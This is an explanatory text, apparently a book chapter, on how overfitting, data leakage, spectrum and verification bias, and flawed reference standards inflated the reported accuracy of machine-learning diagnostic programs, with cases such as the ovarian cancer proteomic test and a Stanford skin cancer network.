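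### Choosing the best of many programs

Cruz and Wishart found that only about 17% of the papers they reviewed had tested more than one kind of learning program, and they urged developers to try several. This is sensible, but it adds another upward bias to the reported performance if developers use the same patients to choose the best program and to measure how well it works.

Suppose 100 networks are all exactly 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently. If a developer tests them on the same 60 patients and keeps the best, the winner will score about 92% on average by luck alone. With ten networks the figure is about 88%, and with 100 networks and 300 patients it is about 86%. Real networks tend to fail on the same patients, which usually reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

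Ghaderzadeh, Fein and Standring (2013), in *Comparing Performance of Different Neural Networks for Early Detection of Cancer*, used records of 360 men, 181 with prostate cancer and 179 with benign enlargement. For one type of network, they tried between 1 and 100 hidden units, several mathematical functions for the units, and a range of training settings, and kept the best-performing combination. They tuned three other types by trial and error. The best of the four types classified 54 of 60 new cases (90%) correctly. They describe no separate group of patients for making these choices, so some of that accuracy may be luck. Even without any selection, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 96%.

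They also seem to have tested the winning and lowest-scoring networks on different sets of 60 men, which would rule out a paired test. The winning network's percentages fit a group of 32 men with cancer and 28 without, while the lowest-scoring network's fit 23 with cancer and 37 without. A third network's accuracy of 87% is lower than both its sensitivity (88.6%) and its specificity (90.3%), which is impossible for a single test because accuracy always lies between the other two.

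Nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another, is the standard way to avoid choosing a program and scoring it on the same patients. With 300 patients, the developer sets aside an outer fold of 30 and compares the candidate programs by five-fold cross-validation on the other 270. The developer then retrains the best program on all 270, tests it once on the 30, and repeats the whole process, including the comparison, for the other nine outer folds. The final score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of program.

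The ten contests may have different winners. This doesn't invalidate the score, but it is a sign that the data don't clearly distinguish the candidates. The main drawback is computing time. With 100 candidate networks, this scheme takes 5,010 rounds of training, compared with 1,000 in an ordinary ten-fold comparison. That was often practical for the small networks of the 2000s.

### Near-perfect scores on public data

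In many papers of the period, researchers studied no new patients. They downloaded a public dataset, ran a new learning method on it, and reported the accuracy as a result in medical diagnosis. They often used the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The original version has 699 samples of cells that doctors had drawn from breast lumps with a fine needle, 458 of them benign and 241 malignant. A physician at the University of Wisconsin had graded each sample from 1 to 10 on nine features, such as how much the cells varied in size.

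Accuracies of 97% or more on these data are common. In *Support vector machines combined with feature selection for breast cancer diagnosis*, Akay (2009) reported 99.51%, the highest figure from several sets of inputs and several ways of dividing the data.

Overfitting only partly explains such scores. The problem is also fairly easy once an expert has examined the cells under a microscope and summarized their appearance in nine grades, because the program only has to combine them. A score of 97% is little evidence of how well the program would do with another doctor's grades, and no evidence of whether a computer could read the slides itself.

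Reusing the same samples makes the highest scores even harder to interpret. About 683 of the samples have no missing values, so an accuracy of 97% measured on them has a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.3 points. Moving from 97% to 99% means getting about 14 more samples right. If hundreds of teams try their methods on these samples and publish mainly the improvements, some team will reach 99% partly by luck, even if every team cross-validates correctly. No single team's nested cross-validation can correct for this, because the highest scores are selected from the results of many teams.

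Public datasets let researchers compare methods on identical cases. The two prostate cancer networks in Tehran were apparently not tested on identical cases. Public datasets are much less useful for showing that a program is ready for patients, because each new paper on the Wisconsin data uses the same women as the earlier ones.

### What reviewers found at the time

Statisticians noticed these problems early. In 2000, Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher published *On the misuses of artificial neural networks for prognostic and diagnostic classification in oncology*, a survey of the most frequent mistakes in the cancer literature. *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making* cites their work and lists the main faults: most studies did not use an independent test set, many did not even use cross-validation, and most paid little attention to overfitting.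 As a result, the published error rates were usually far too low. In *Artificial neural networks in oncology*, a summary of the project, the three statisticians concluded that there was so far no evidence that neural networks represented real progress in the diagnosis and prognosis of cancer.

Cooper (2002), in *Knowledge Processing and Decision Support Systems*, agreed with most of the criticism but not with its focus on neural networks. He doubted medical researchers were building or testing traditional statistical models any better. He also thought specialists in neural networks already knew about these problems and were avoiding them, while clinical researchers lagged behind. Cooper hoped nobody would have to write a similar paper about support vector machines in ten years.

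In *Logistic regression and artificial neural network classification models*, Dreiseitl and Ohno-Machado (2002) set out criteria for judging both kinds of model and checked how well a sample of medical papers met them.

Smith, Nugent and McClean complained in 2002 about the evaluation of "black box" systems. A year later, they searched Medline for neural network papers and judged that only about 12.5% had evaluated the network's performance adequately. The figure depends on their own standard of adequacy, but even if three times as many papers had adequate evaluations, most would still have failed.

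Cruz and Wishart's evidence is less direct, because they reviewed 79 studies of cancer risk, recurrence, survival and response to treatment and left out diagnostic papers. They estimated that there were more than 1,500 papers on machine learning and cancer, the vast majority about detecting or classifying tumours. Among the studies they reviewed, they found that a "disturbing number" lacked sufficient internal or external validation or had far too few training cases. Yet they concluded that most of the studies were generally well constructed and reasonably well validated, which is hard to reconcile with that finding unless "reasonably" means a low standard.

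Much more recent reviews found the same faults. *Early Detection of Glottic Cancer Through Machine Learning and Acoustic Voice Analysis* rated the analysis in all 17 studies it assessed as being at high risk of bias. One of those studies reported 100% accuracy using a deep network and only 30 cancer cases, which the reviewers took as a strong sign of memorisation. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* cites a review of prognostic models in cancer that rated 84% at high risk of bias, most often because the developers had too few patients and relied on splitting a single dataset. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, which covers 22 studies of small lung nodules, the median test set had about 90 nodules. With a test set of that size, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of more than seven percentage points either way.

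## Test data that leaked into training

Leakage happens when a model receives information about the test cases that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. A developer can follow the steps of cross-validation and still report an accuracy that is far too high if the leak happened before the data were first split.

Developers of diagnostic programs let information leak in four main ways. They chose the program's inputs using data from all the patients, including those in the test set, put records from the same patient in both the training and test sets, rescaled or rebalanced the data before splitting it, or used inputs that existed only because someone had already made the diagnosis.

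### Choosing the inputs on all the patients

Around 2000, cancer researchers began using microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. A typical study measured thousands of genes in fewer than 100 patients. Most of the genes had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so developers usually picked the few that best separated the diagnostic groups and trained the program on those.

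Suppose a study has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 markers that are each randomly positive or negative with equal probability. By luck, about 13 of the markers will match the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients. A program that takes a majority vote of those 13 markers will diagnose nearly all 20 patients correctly. Leaving one patient out and testing the program on that patient won't reveal the problem, because the markers were chosen using all 20 diagnoses, including that patient's. On a new patient, the program will be right only half the time, because the markers are unrelated to the illness.

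Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, used 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 normal, with the measured activity of 2,000 genes in each. They shuffled the tumour and normal labels at random, so that the genes could not predict them. They trained a support vector machine, repeatedly discarding the genes that contributed least, and averaged the results over 20 shuffles.

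| How they estimated the error | Error on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| On the training samples themselves | 0% with 128 genes |
| Leave-one-out, after choosing genes on all 62 samples | Near 0% with 128 genes, about 10% with 8 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, choosing genes afresh in each fold | 40% to 45% |

The last row is about right, because a program that called 65% of these samples tumours at random would be wrong about 46% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong half the time if the groups were equal in size. In the second row, a program that has learned nothing appears to be at least 90% accurate.

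The remedy is to repeat the gene selection in every fold, using only that fold's training patients. This makes the score fair, but each fold tends to produce a different set of genes, often sharing only a few with the original list. That is awkward for researchers who want to report which genes matter.

The leak distorted the error estimates less when the labels were the true ones. A simple classifier on the colon samples had a minimum error of 6.5% with the leak, using three genes, but its error settled at about 15% with eight or more genes once the leak was corrected. The corresponding errors for telling two types of leukaemia apart were 0% and about 5%. The leak exaggerated a real result, because these genes do carry information about the tissue.

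The exaggeration is also greater when developers have more inputs to choose from. The İzmir team chose four of about a dozen measurements using data from all 300 men, which would inflate the accuracy much less than choosing three of 2,000 genes using 62 samples.

Test data can leak into training even when the test group is separate, if researchers use that group's data to choose the model's inputs. Ambroise and McLachlan describe a team that selected genes using all the samples, then randomly divided the samples into training and test groups 200 times and averaged the results. The team had therefore already used the samples in every test group to select the genes.

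Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, checked how often test data leaked into training in studies that linked gene activity to relapse, death or response to treatment. Of the 42 papers from 2004 that they examined in detail, 28 built a program to predict the outcome, and 12 of those gave a biased estimate of its accuracy. These were prognostic studies, but diagnostic studies of the time used the same methods.

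Cross-validation accounted for the problem. Of the 13 studies that cross-validated, 12 had used the test patients' outcomes beforehand, while none of the 15 with a separate test group had. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset in theory, but a developer is much less likely to contaminate a test group kept in a separate file. The separate test groups were small, though, with a median of 25 patients.

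Dupuy and Simon also looked for two other basic statistical flaws, and half of the 42 papers had at least one of the three. One was testing thousands of genes without adequately controlling false positives. The other was grouping patients by genes already picked for their link to the outcome, then presenting the match between groups and outcome as a discovery. Papers in well-regarded journals had these flaws too, including 10 of the 20 in journals with an impact factor between 6 and 10.

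Ambroise and McLachlan had published their warning two years earlier. In 2006, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* called the bias well known but still listed nine publications whose results contained it.

### Records of one patient on both sides

Many diagnostic datasets contain far more records than people. A wearable sensor produces hundreds of readings from each wearer, and one blood slide yields over a hundred images of cells. If developers split the records at random rather than by person, they train the program on some of a person's records and test it on the others.

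*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten records. If a program is tested on one of the records with a speed of 0.4, the other nine are in its training data, all labelled healthy, so it labels this one healthy too. It scores 100% by recognising the four individuals. When the developer instead keeps all of the test person's records out of training, accuracy falls to roughly 50%.

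Saeb and colleagues measured the effect of splitting data by record instead of by person, using public motion-sensor data from phones carried by 30 people. The task was to recognise six activities, such as walking and lying down, rather than to diagnose a condition. Splitting by record gave an error of about 2%, regardless of how many people they included. Splitting by person gave an error of 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30.

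"The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning" reviewed 62 papers from 2010 onwards that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 (45%) had split their data by record, so the same person's records could be in both the training and test sets. The median error was 5.6% in the papers that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person, though some of that gap may come from differences in the conditions studied. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often, so they don't seem to have discounted the better scores.

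*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains a debate between Saeb and colleagues and two reviewers of their paper about its conclusion. Little objected that each person's data often form a separate cluster, so leaving a person out removes part of the pattern from the training data. The program may then do badly because it was trained on nothing similar. Little also pointed out that splitting by person leaves other false clues in place. For example, if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a program can score well by detecting age.

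Varoquaux agreed that a different split can only measure such a problem, not fix it, but argued that developers must test a program meant for new patients on new patients. Saeb and colleagues replied that splitting by record would let a program diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

For diagnosis, Saeb and Varoquaux have the better argument. A clinic's next patient will also be absent from the training data, so the loss of accuracy that Little describes will also occur in clinical use. Little's objection is stronger when a study has very few participants. The fall from 27% to 7% in the phone data suggests that a test with only a few people can make a method look worse than it would with more. The point about age applies however the data are split between training and testing.

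The problem continued in image research. *MalariaNet* (2026) describes a public collection of 27,558 blood cell images from about 200 patients' slides. Researchers usually split the collection by cell, so images from the same slide can end up in both the training and test sets. Every filename contains the slide's identifier, so splitting by slide would have taken very little extra work.

### Rescaling and balancing before the split

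Before training, developers often rescale each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these figures from all the patients, the test patients affect the training data. The effect is usually small in a dataset of reasonable size, because the two figures contain very little information about any one patient and none directly about the diagnosis.

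Balancing the data by duplicating records can do much more harm. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and the developer includes each ill patient's record nine times to match the 90 healthy patients. If the developer then sets aside a random 30% of the records for testing, almost every ill record in the test group has an identical copy in the training group. A program that memorises its training cases will detect nearly all the ill records in the test group. About half of the test records also show disease, compared with a tenth of the original patients, so the measured accuracy no longer describes the population that the data came from.

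Some balancing methods create new cases by blending similar real ones. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (2025) gives an example in which a programmer applies one of these methods, SMOTE, to the whole dataset before splitting it. The artificial training cases may then be made partly from test patients' data. Splitting first and balancing only the training group avoids this, and may only require swapping two lines of code.

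### Inputs that depend on the diagnosis

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs used to treat it. Patients take these drugs mostly because a doctor has already diagnosed them. A program trained this way could score very well on past records but be of little use for undiagnosed patients.

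No method of splitting the patients prevents this. A test at another hospital may not expose it either, since that hospital's records will also list the drugs.

A laboratory can leak the diagnosis into the inputs less visibly by handling samples from sick and healthy people differently. The best-known case from this period involved a blood test for ovarian cancer.

### The ovarian cancer blood test

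In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in the blood could identify ovarian cancer, even at an early stage, when doctors rarely find it. Their laboratory put each blood sample on a coated plate, fired a laser at it, and timed how long the charged molecules took to fly down a tube. This produced a spectrum of 15,154 intensities for each woman, one for each mass-to-charge ratio. A search program then tried sets of 5 to 20 of these values, combining the most successful sets over 250 rounds.

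The team trained the program on 50 women with cancer and 50 without. In the test group, it identified all 50 cancers, correctly classified 47 of 50 healthy women as cancer-free, and put all 16 women with benign disease into a third category, "other". A specificity of 94% would be a serious limitation in screening. If 1 woman in 2,500 had the cancer, the test would give about 150 false positives for each cancer it found. But the result attracted a great deal of attention, and the team put its spectra online, along with two further datasets.

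Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalysed all three datasets. In the first, the 16 benign samples looked quite different from all the others and very similar to spectra from the second dataset, for which the laboratory had used a different type of plate. This suggests that the laboratory changed its procedure partway through the first experiment. The program may have detected that change rather than benign disease.

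The third dataset had new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without. A single value classified 238 of the 253 samples correctly, but it did not separate the groups in the second dataset. The five values that the original team had reported for the second dataset failed on the third. Two values in a region where the machine records mostly noise separated the groups in the third dataset perfectly. Noise should not differ between women with and without cancer, so this difference is a strong sign that the laboratory processed the two groups' samples differently.

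Another research group then reported that 18 values chosen on the second dataset classified the third perfectly. This was weak confirmation, because Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) found in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* that 18 values picked at random did nearly as well. At 13 of the 18 reported values, the direction of the difference was also reversed between the datasets, so a protein that was higher in women with cancer in one was higher in healthy women in the other. According to *Signal in noise* (2005), the group that reported the perfect classification had already said that it did not perform the analysis as described.

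Petricoin's group defended its work in a 2004 commentary. The group said the laboratory had mixed cancer and control samples at random on every plate, which would rule out this kind of bias, so the separation at very low masses might be real biology that nobody yet understood. It also said that it calibrated the machine by a strict procedure, and that critics should pay more attention to its newer data from a higher-resolution instrument.

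By December 2004 the group's own website stated that the samples in the third dataset "were not randomized", so the group could not use random mixing to answer the objection. In the newer data, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a breakdown had affected mainly the later samples. The group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise those samples. It thereby conceded the main point, because if every cancer sample goes through the machine after every control, a program can reach 100% by detecting a change in the machine. The spectra may still contain some signal from the cancer, but these experiments can't separate it from the effects of handling.

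Correlogic had meanwhile planned to sell OvaCheck, a test based on the method, through two large American laboratory chains, Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp. In February, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent its *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004), which cited reports of the plan and the legal definition of a medical device. Correlogic asked the agency not to regulate the test, according to the FDA's letter of July 2004. When the agency required formal approval for the software, the company planned to remove the software from the laboratories and run the analysis itself, as The Gray Sheet's *PMA Required For OvaCheck Software, FDA Tells Correlogic* reported.

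Correlogic eventually dropped the American launch. The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck* reports that the company later obtained a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, for a test with the same name. This version measured eight proteins to estimate whether a known pelvic mass was malignant, a different task from screening women without symptoms.

### How common leakage was

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. In 2023 they had 22 reviews, which covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

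These totals are a minimum and not a rate, since they depend on which fields someone has checked. The share of affected papers in the medical reviews varies widely, from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to 21 of 24 in one listed only under medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan also define leakage broadly, counting papers with no test group, which is plain overfitting, and papers whose test patients don't represent the population being studied. They suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers look harder for errors, and that the total is a vast underestimate.

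Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, checked 95 articles on diagnosing schizophrenia with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The articles came from recent reviews, and many were probably published after 2019. In 41, the developers had put segments of the same person's recording in both the training and test data. In 34, they had chosen the model's inputs using the whole dataset, including the test data. Fourteen articles had both faults, so about 65% had at least one.

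The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% in studies with leakage and 86% in studies without it. These were different studies, but six of the papers had tried both kinds of split on the same data, and their average accuracy fell from 99% with leakage to 88% without. Racz and Csukly also ran their own tests on three public datasets. They used a combination of decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions, to measure the effect of the split, and a support vector machine to measure the effect of the choice of inputs.

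| Dataset | People | Accuracy when splitting by segment, then by person | Accuracy when choosing inputs on everyone, then within each fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 95.4%, then 82.3% | 90.9%, then 80.8% |
| RepOD | 28 | 97.5%, then 64.7% | 63.8%, then 56.4% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 94.4%, then 64.9% | 81.4%, then 72.8% |

About half the people in each dataset had schizophrenia, so guessing would be right about half the time. The smallest dataset gave the highest score when segments of one person's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the lowest score when each person's segments were kept in a single set.

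Other recent evidence is mixed. *Novel applications of machine learning and computational neuroscience models to neuroimaging* cites a review of 244 imaging studies of Parkinson's disease, in which only 20% met five minimum standards and leakage was among the most common failings. But *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, based on what the papers reported. This suggests that practice, or at least how developers describe it, has improved somewhat, but it doesn't make the accuracy figures in earlier papers more reliable.

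### What a reader could detect

Most papers list their input variables, so a careful reader can often find unsuitable ones, though it takes medical knowledge to recognise a variable that is a consequence of the diagnosis. The methods section sometimes shows the order of steps too, and if the best genes were chosen before cross-validation, the score is biased. To check whether one person's records had been split between training and test data, Saeb and colleagues looked for studies with more folds than people, where such splitting is unavoidable.

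Many papers don't give enough detail for readers to check for leakage. In 13 of the 95 articles they reviewed, Racz and Csukly could not tell how the developers had split the data, and in 10 they could not tell how the developers had chosen the inputs. A near-perfect score is a reason to suspect leakage in such cases. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) examined 44 studies and found that those with near-perfect scores tended to use less rigorous methods.

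Readers of a paper usually can't see mistakes in its code. A paper may state that the developers kept the test group separate, even though their program rescaled or balanced all the data before splitting it. Most of the reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected examined only the text of papers, so they would have missed these errors. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran published models for predicting civil wars, they found leaks that nobody could have caught by reading the papers.

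Differences in how samples were handled are the hardest to find, because the researchers may not know about them. The *Lancet* article stated that the laboratory had run cancer and control samples together and that the operators did not know which was which. Baggerly and colleagues could challenge this only because Petricoin's group had published the spectra.

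## Which patients were tested and who decided the true diagnosis

Even without leakage, a program can score much better in a study than it would in a clinic, because the people in the study are easier to diagnose. Suppose researchers test a program for heart disease on patients from a cardiac ward and on healthy hospital staff. They will learn whether it can tell these two groups apart, which doctors can already do. Doctors need help with the breathless patient who may have heart disease, asthma or neither.

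This problem is called spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, so it was over twenty years old when most of the medical AI studies in question began.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

In a diagnostic case-control study, researchers select people already diagnosed with the disease and, separately, people without it. In a consecutive series, they instead enrol every patient who arrives with suspected disease and then find out who has it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in case-control studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy".

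Here is an invented program, tested both ways. Its behaviour towards each kind of patient is the same in both studies.

| Kind of patient | Program is right in | Case-control study | Consecutive series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 95% | 95 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Mild disease | 60% | none enrolled | 48 of 80 |
| Healthy | 98% | 98 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Another illness with similar symptoms | 74% | none enrolled | 111 of 150 |
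| **Sensitivity** | | **95%** | **67%** |
| **Specificity** | | **98%** | **80%** |

The formula for positive predictive value adjusts for how common a disease is but assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it can't correct for differences in them between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study of 40 patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, and about 96% of its positive results are right. A family doctor who knows that only 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection would use the formula to lower that figure to 78%. But in a general population the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%, so only 50% of the doctor's positive results would be right.

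The errors can go in either direction. Many diseases are matters of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the dividing line. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, moving a test from a hospital to a population with less disease lowered its sensitivity and raised its specificity. Sensitivity fell because more of the people with the disease were near that line. In 6,909 real studies of diagnostic tests, sensitivity likewise tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common.

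Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues measured the effect directly in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (2021), using a deep network that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, from an ECG. They had records of 258,607 patients at the Mayo Clinic, with ultrasound of the heart as the reference standard. They trained one version of the network without patients who had mild or moderate stenosis or certain other valve problems. On test patients selected in the same way, it had an AUC of 0.91 and a sensitivity and specificity of 84% each. On the full range of patients, the AUC was 0.86, the sensitivity 83% and the specificity 73%.

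Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest, and it is when measured by AUC. But only about 2.5% of the 102,926 patients in the full test group had severe stenosis, so the loss of specificity means roughly 27,000 false alarms instead of 16,000. A second network, trained on the full range of patients, reached an AUC of 0.87, barely better than the first. Training on clear cases therefore did little harm to the network's performance, but testing on them overstated it.

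Sensitivity also depends on how severe the patients' disease is. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports that a related network missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. Its sensitivity would therefore be 80% in a hospital where four in five cases are severe and the rest moderate, and 71% if those proportions were reversed.

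### Patients who never had the reference test

Ideally, every patient in the study has the same reference test. Often that isn't possible, because few people will agree to a biopsy when nothing seems to be wrong. Verification bias arises when the result of the test being studied, or something related to it, affects who gets the reference test.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a program has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. It flags 80 patients with cancer and 90 without. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags but only a random tenth of those it clears, and the researchers analyse only the patients who had a biopsy.

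| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all biopsied | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared, one in ten biopsied | 2 of 20 | 81 of 810 |

The sensitivity now appears to be 98% (80 of 82) and the specificity 47% (81 of 171). The sensitivity appears so high because nobody looked for most of the cancers the program missed.

When developers used old records, doctors had chosen whom to biopsy before the program existed, but they had based that choice on earlier findings. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that choosing patients this way makes sense in medical practice but is a poor basis for research on accuracy. The more closely a program responds to the signs that worried the doctors, the more its results will resemble the table above. This may partly explain why PERFEX and the physicians reading the same heart scans had such low specificities when judged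 against angiography.

Researchers can keep patients who had no biopsy in a study by using a second reference standard for them, usually follow-up. This is called differential verification. Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022), in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reviewed 13 studies of programs that read screening mammograms. Eight had radiologists read a selected set of images, and all eight determined the true diagnosis from a biopsy or, if there was none, a later negative screening. Only three of the eight stated how long the follow-up lasted. The length matters because a slow-growing cancer that the program correctly flagged counts as a false alarm if follow-up is too short, and a cancer that began after the mammogram counts as a miss if it is too long.

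Only two of the 13 studies checked outcomes against a regional cancer registry, which would also record cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. Anderson and colleagues had concerns about the reference standard in nine studies and about how patients were selected in nine. The selected sets contained 122 to 500 examinations, of which 66 to 160 showed cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

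### When the inputs help to define the disease

Incorporation bias occurs when the reference standard includes information that the program also uses. For example, some of the rheumatology systems in the review by Alder and colleagues were tested against published diagnostic criteria. If the criteria count swollen joints and certain antibodies, a program given the same joint counts and antibody results can score close to 100% by learning to add up the criteria. That score doesn't measure whether the criteria identify the right patients.

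Here the diagnosis results partly from the input. This differs from the leak in which a program "predicted" high blood pressure from the drugs used to treat it, where doctors had prescribed the drugs because of the diagnosis.

Some overlap between a model's inputs and the evidence for the final diagnosis is hard to avoid. Doctors define a heart attack partly by changes in the ECG and in blood markers, and the chest-pain network of Baxt and colleagues used both as inputs. These inputs came from the first assessment, while the final diagnosis could also draw on later tests. Still, the network's output probably agreed with the diagnosis partly because both relied on the ECG and blood markers.

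The problem is also common outside AI. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* reviewed blood tests for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, and found that the most common fault in the reference standard was that it included blood test results. Rutjes (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, found no good evidence on how much this inflates accuracy.

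### When the reference standard is wrong

An imperfect reference standard can make a good program look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the reference method misses 10 of them and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. A perfect program would detect only 90 of the 135 patients labelled ill, giving an apparent sensitivity of 67%. Developers sometimes suggest that such errors explain a disappointing result, and they may be right.

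The calculation assumes that the program and the reference method make unrelated mistakes, which isn't true if the same group supplied both the training labels and the test labels. Suppose a group of dermatologists labels 1,000 photographs by eye, including 100 of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. They always mistake the 30 melanomas that lack dark pigment for something harmless. A network that learns their habits perfectly will flag only the other 70, so its sensitivity will be 100% when measured against their labels but 70% in reality.

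Gulshan and colleagues used a majority vote of ophthalmologists as the true diagnosis for their retinopathy network. The vote cancels out individual slips but keeps any error that most ophthalmologists make from a flat photograph. More photographs, cross-validation or a larger panel with the same training won't reveal such an error. The only remedy is a standard that doesn't depend on the same judgement, such as a biopsy. Where there is none, as with MYCIN's treatment advice, a high score shows only agreement with specialists, and the developers should describe it that way.

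### How large the effects are

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, compared studies of the same test that did and did not have a given fault. They covered 218 evaluations of tests of all kinds, and only 15 met all eight of their criteria for a sound design. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

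$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{sensitivity})\times(1-\text{specificity})}$$

Case-control studies reported diagnostic odds ratios (DORs) three times as high, on average, as studies of ordinary clinical patients. A threefold difference in DOR can correspond to a much smaller difference in sensitivity and specificity. For example, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each has a DOR of 81, while a test with 84% each has a DOR of about 27. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for each fault.

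| Fault in the study | DOR relative to sound studies (95% interval) | What a reported 90% and 90% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and controls sampled separately | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 84% and 84% |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 86% and 86% |
| No criteria given for the test | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.5) | 87% and 87% |
| No description of the patients | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) | 88% and 88% |
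| Reference test read with knowledge of the result | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 89% and 89% |

These are averages, and later research makes them look less certain. In an analysis of 487 other studies, comparing severe cases with healthy controls gave a ratio of 4.9, but only five studies had used this design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. In a larger analysis of 705 studies, the effect of case-control designs was not statistically significant and varied widely between tests, though using different reference tests still raised the DOR by a factor of 1.8. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) nevertheless found consistent evidence of effects from case-control designs, the reference standard, verification and disease severity. These effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

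An analysis based on the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) could also miss verification bias entirely. In the biopsy example above, the DOR is 36 both for all 1,000 patients and for the 253 who had a biopsy, although sensitivity is 18 points higher and specificity 43 points lower in the biopsy group.

A study of obvious cases and healthy volunteers usually overstates a program's accuracy, but the size of the error depends on the disease and the program, and nobody can work it out from the published accuracy alone. Subtracting six points from every published figure would therefore be wrong.

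### Photographs of skin lesions

The best-known skin program of the period has several of these problems, and its developers were open about most of them. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues trained a network at Stanford University on about 127,000 images. They then tested it on three tasks, using images of growths diagnosed by biopsy. One task was to distinguish common skin cancers from seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The other two were to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles, first in photographs and then in images from a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument. The AUC was above 0.91 on each task, and the network did better than most of the 21 or more dermatologists who judged the same images.

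Biopsy was the right choice of reference standard. The team had also tested the network on images labelled by dermatologists, but described that result as inconclusive because biopsy had not confirmed all the labels. Using biopsied lesions also made the benign cases harder to classify than randomly selected moles or healthy skin, since someone usually has to be suspicious of a mole before it is removed.

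In other respects, the tests were much easier than clinical practice. The developers removed blurry and distant images from the test sets. Between 25% and 64% of the lesions in the comparisons with dermatologists were malignant. Each test offered only two possible answers, so the network never had to tell a melanoma from a seborrheic keratosis, although the two can look alike. The network was 55% accurate at sorting images into nine disease groups, about the same as the two dermatologists who tried. Esteva and colleagues wrote that further research would have to cover the full range of lesions that doctors see in practice.

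A collection of clinical photographs also contains clues to what doctors thought at the time. Members of the Stanford group later reported that their algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so the ruler was evidence about the diagnosis beyond what the skin showed.

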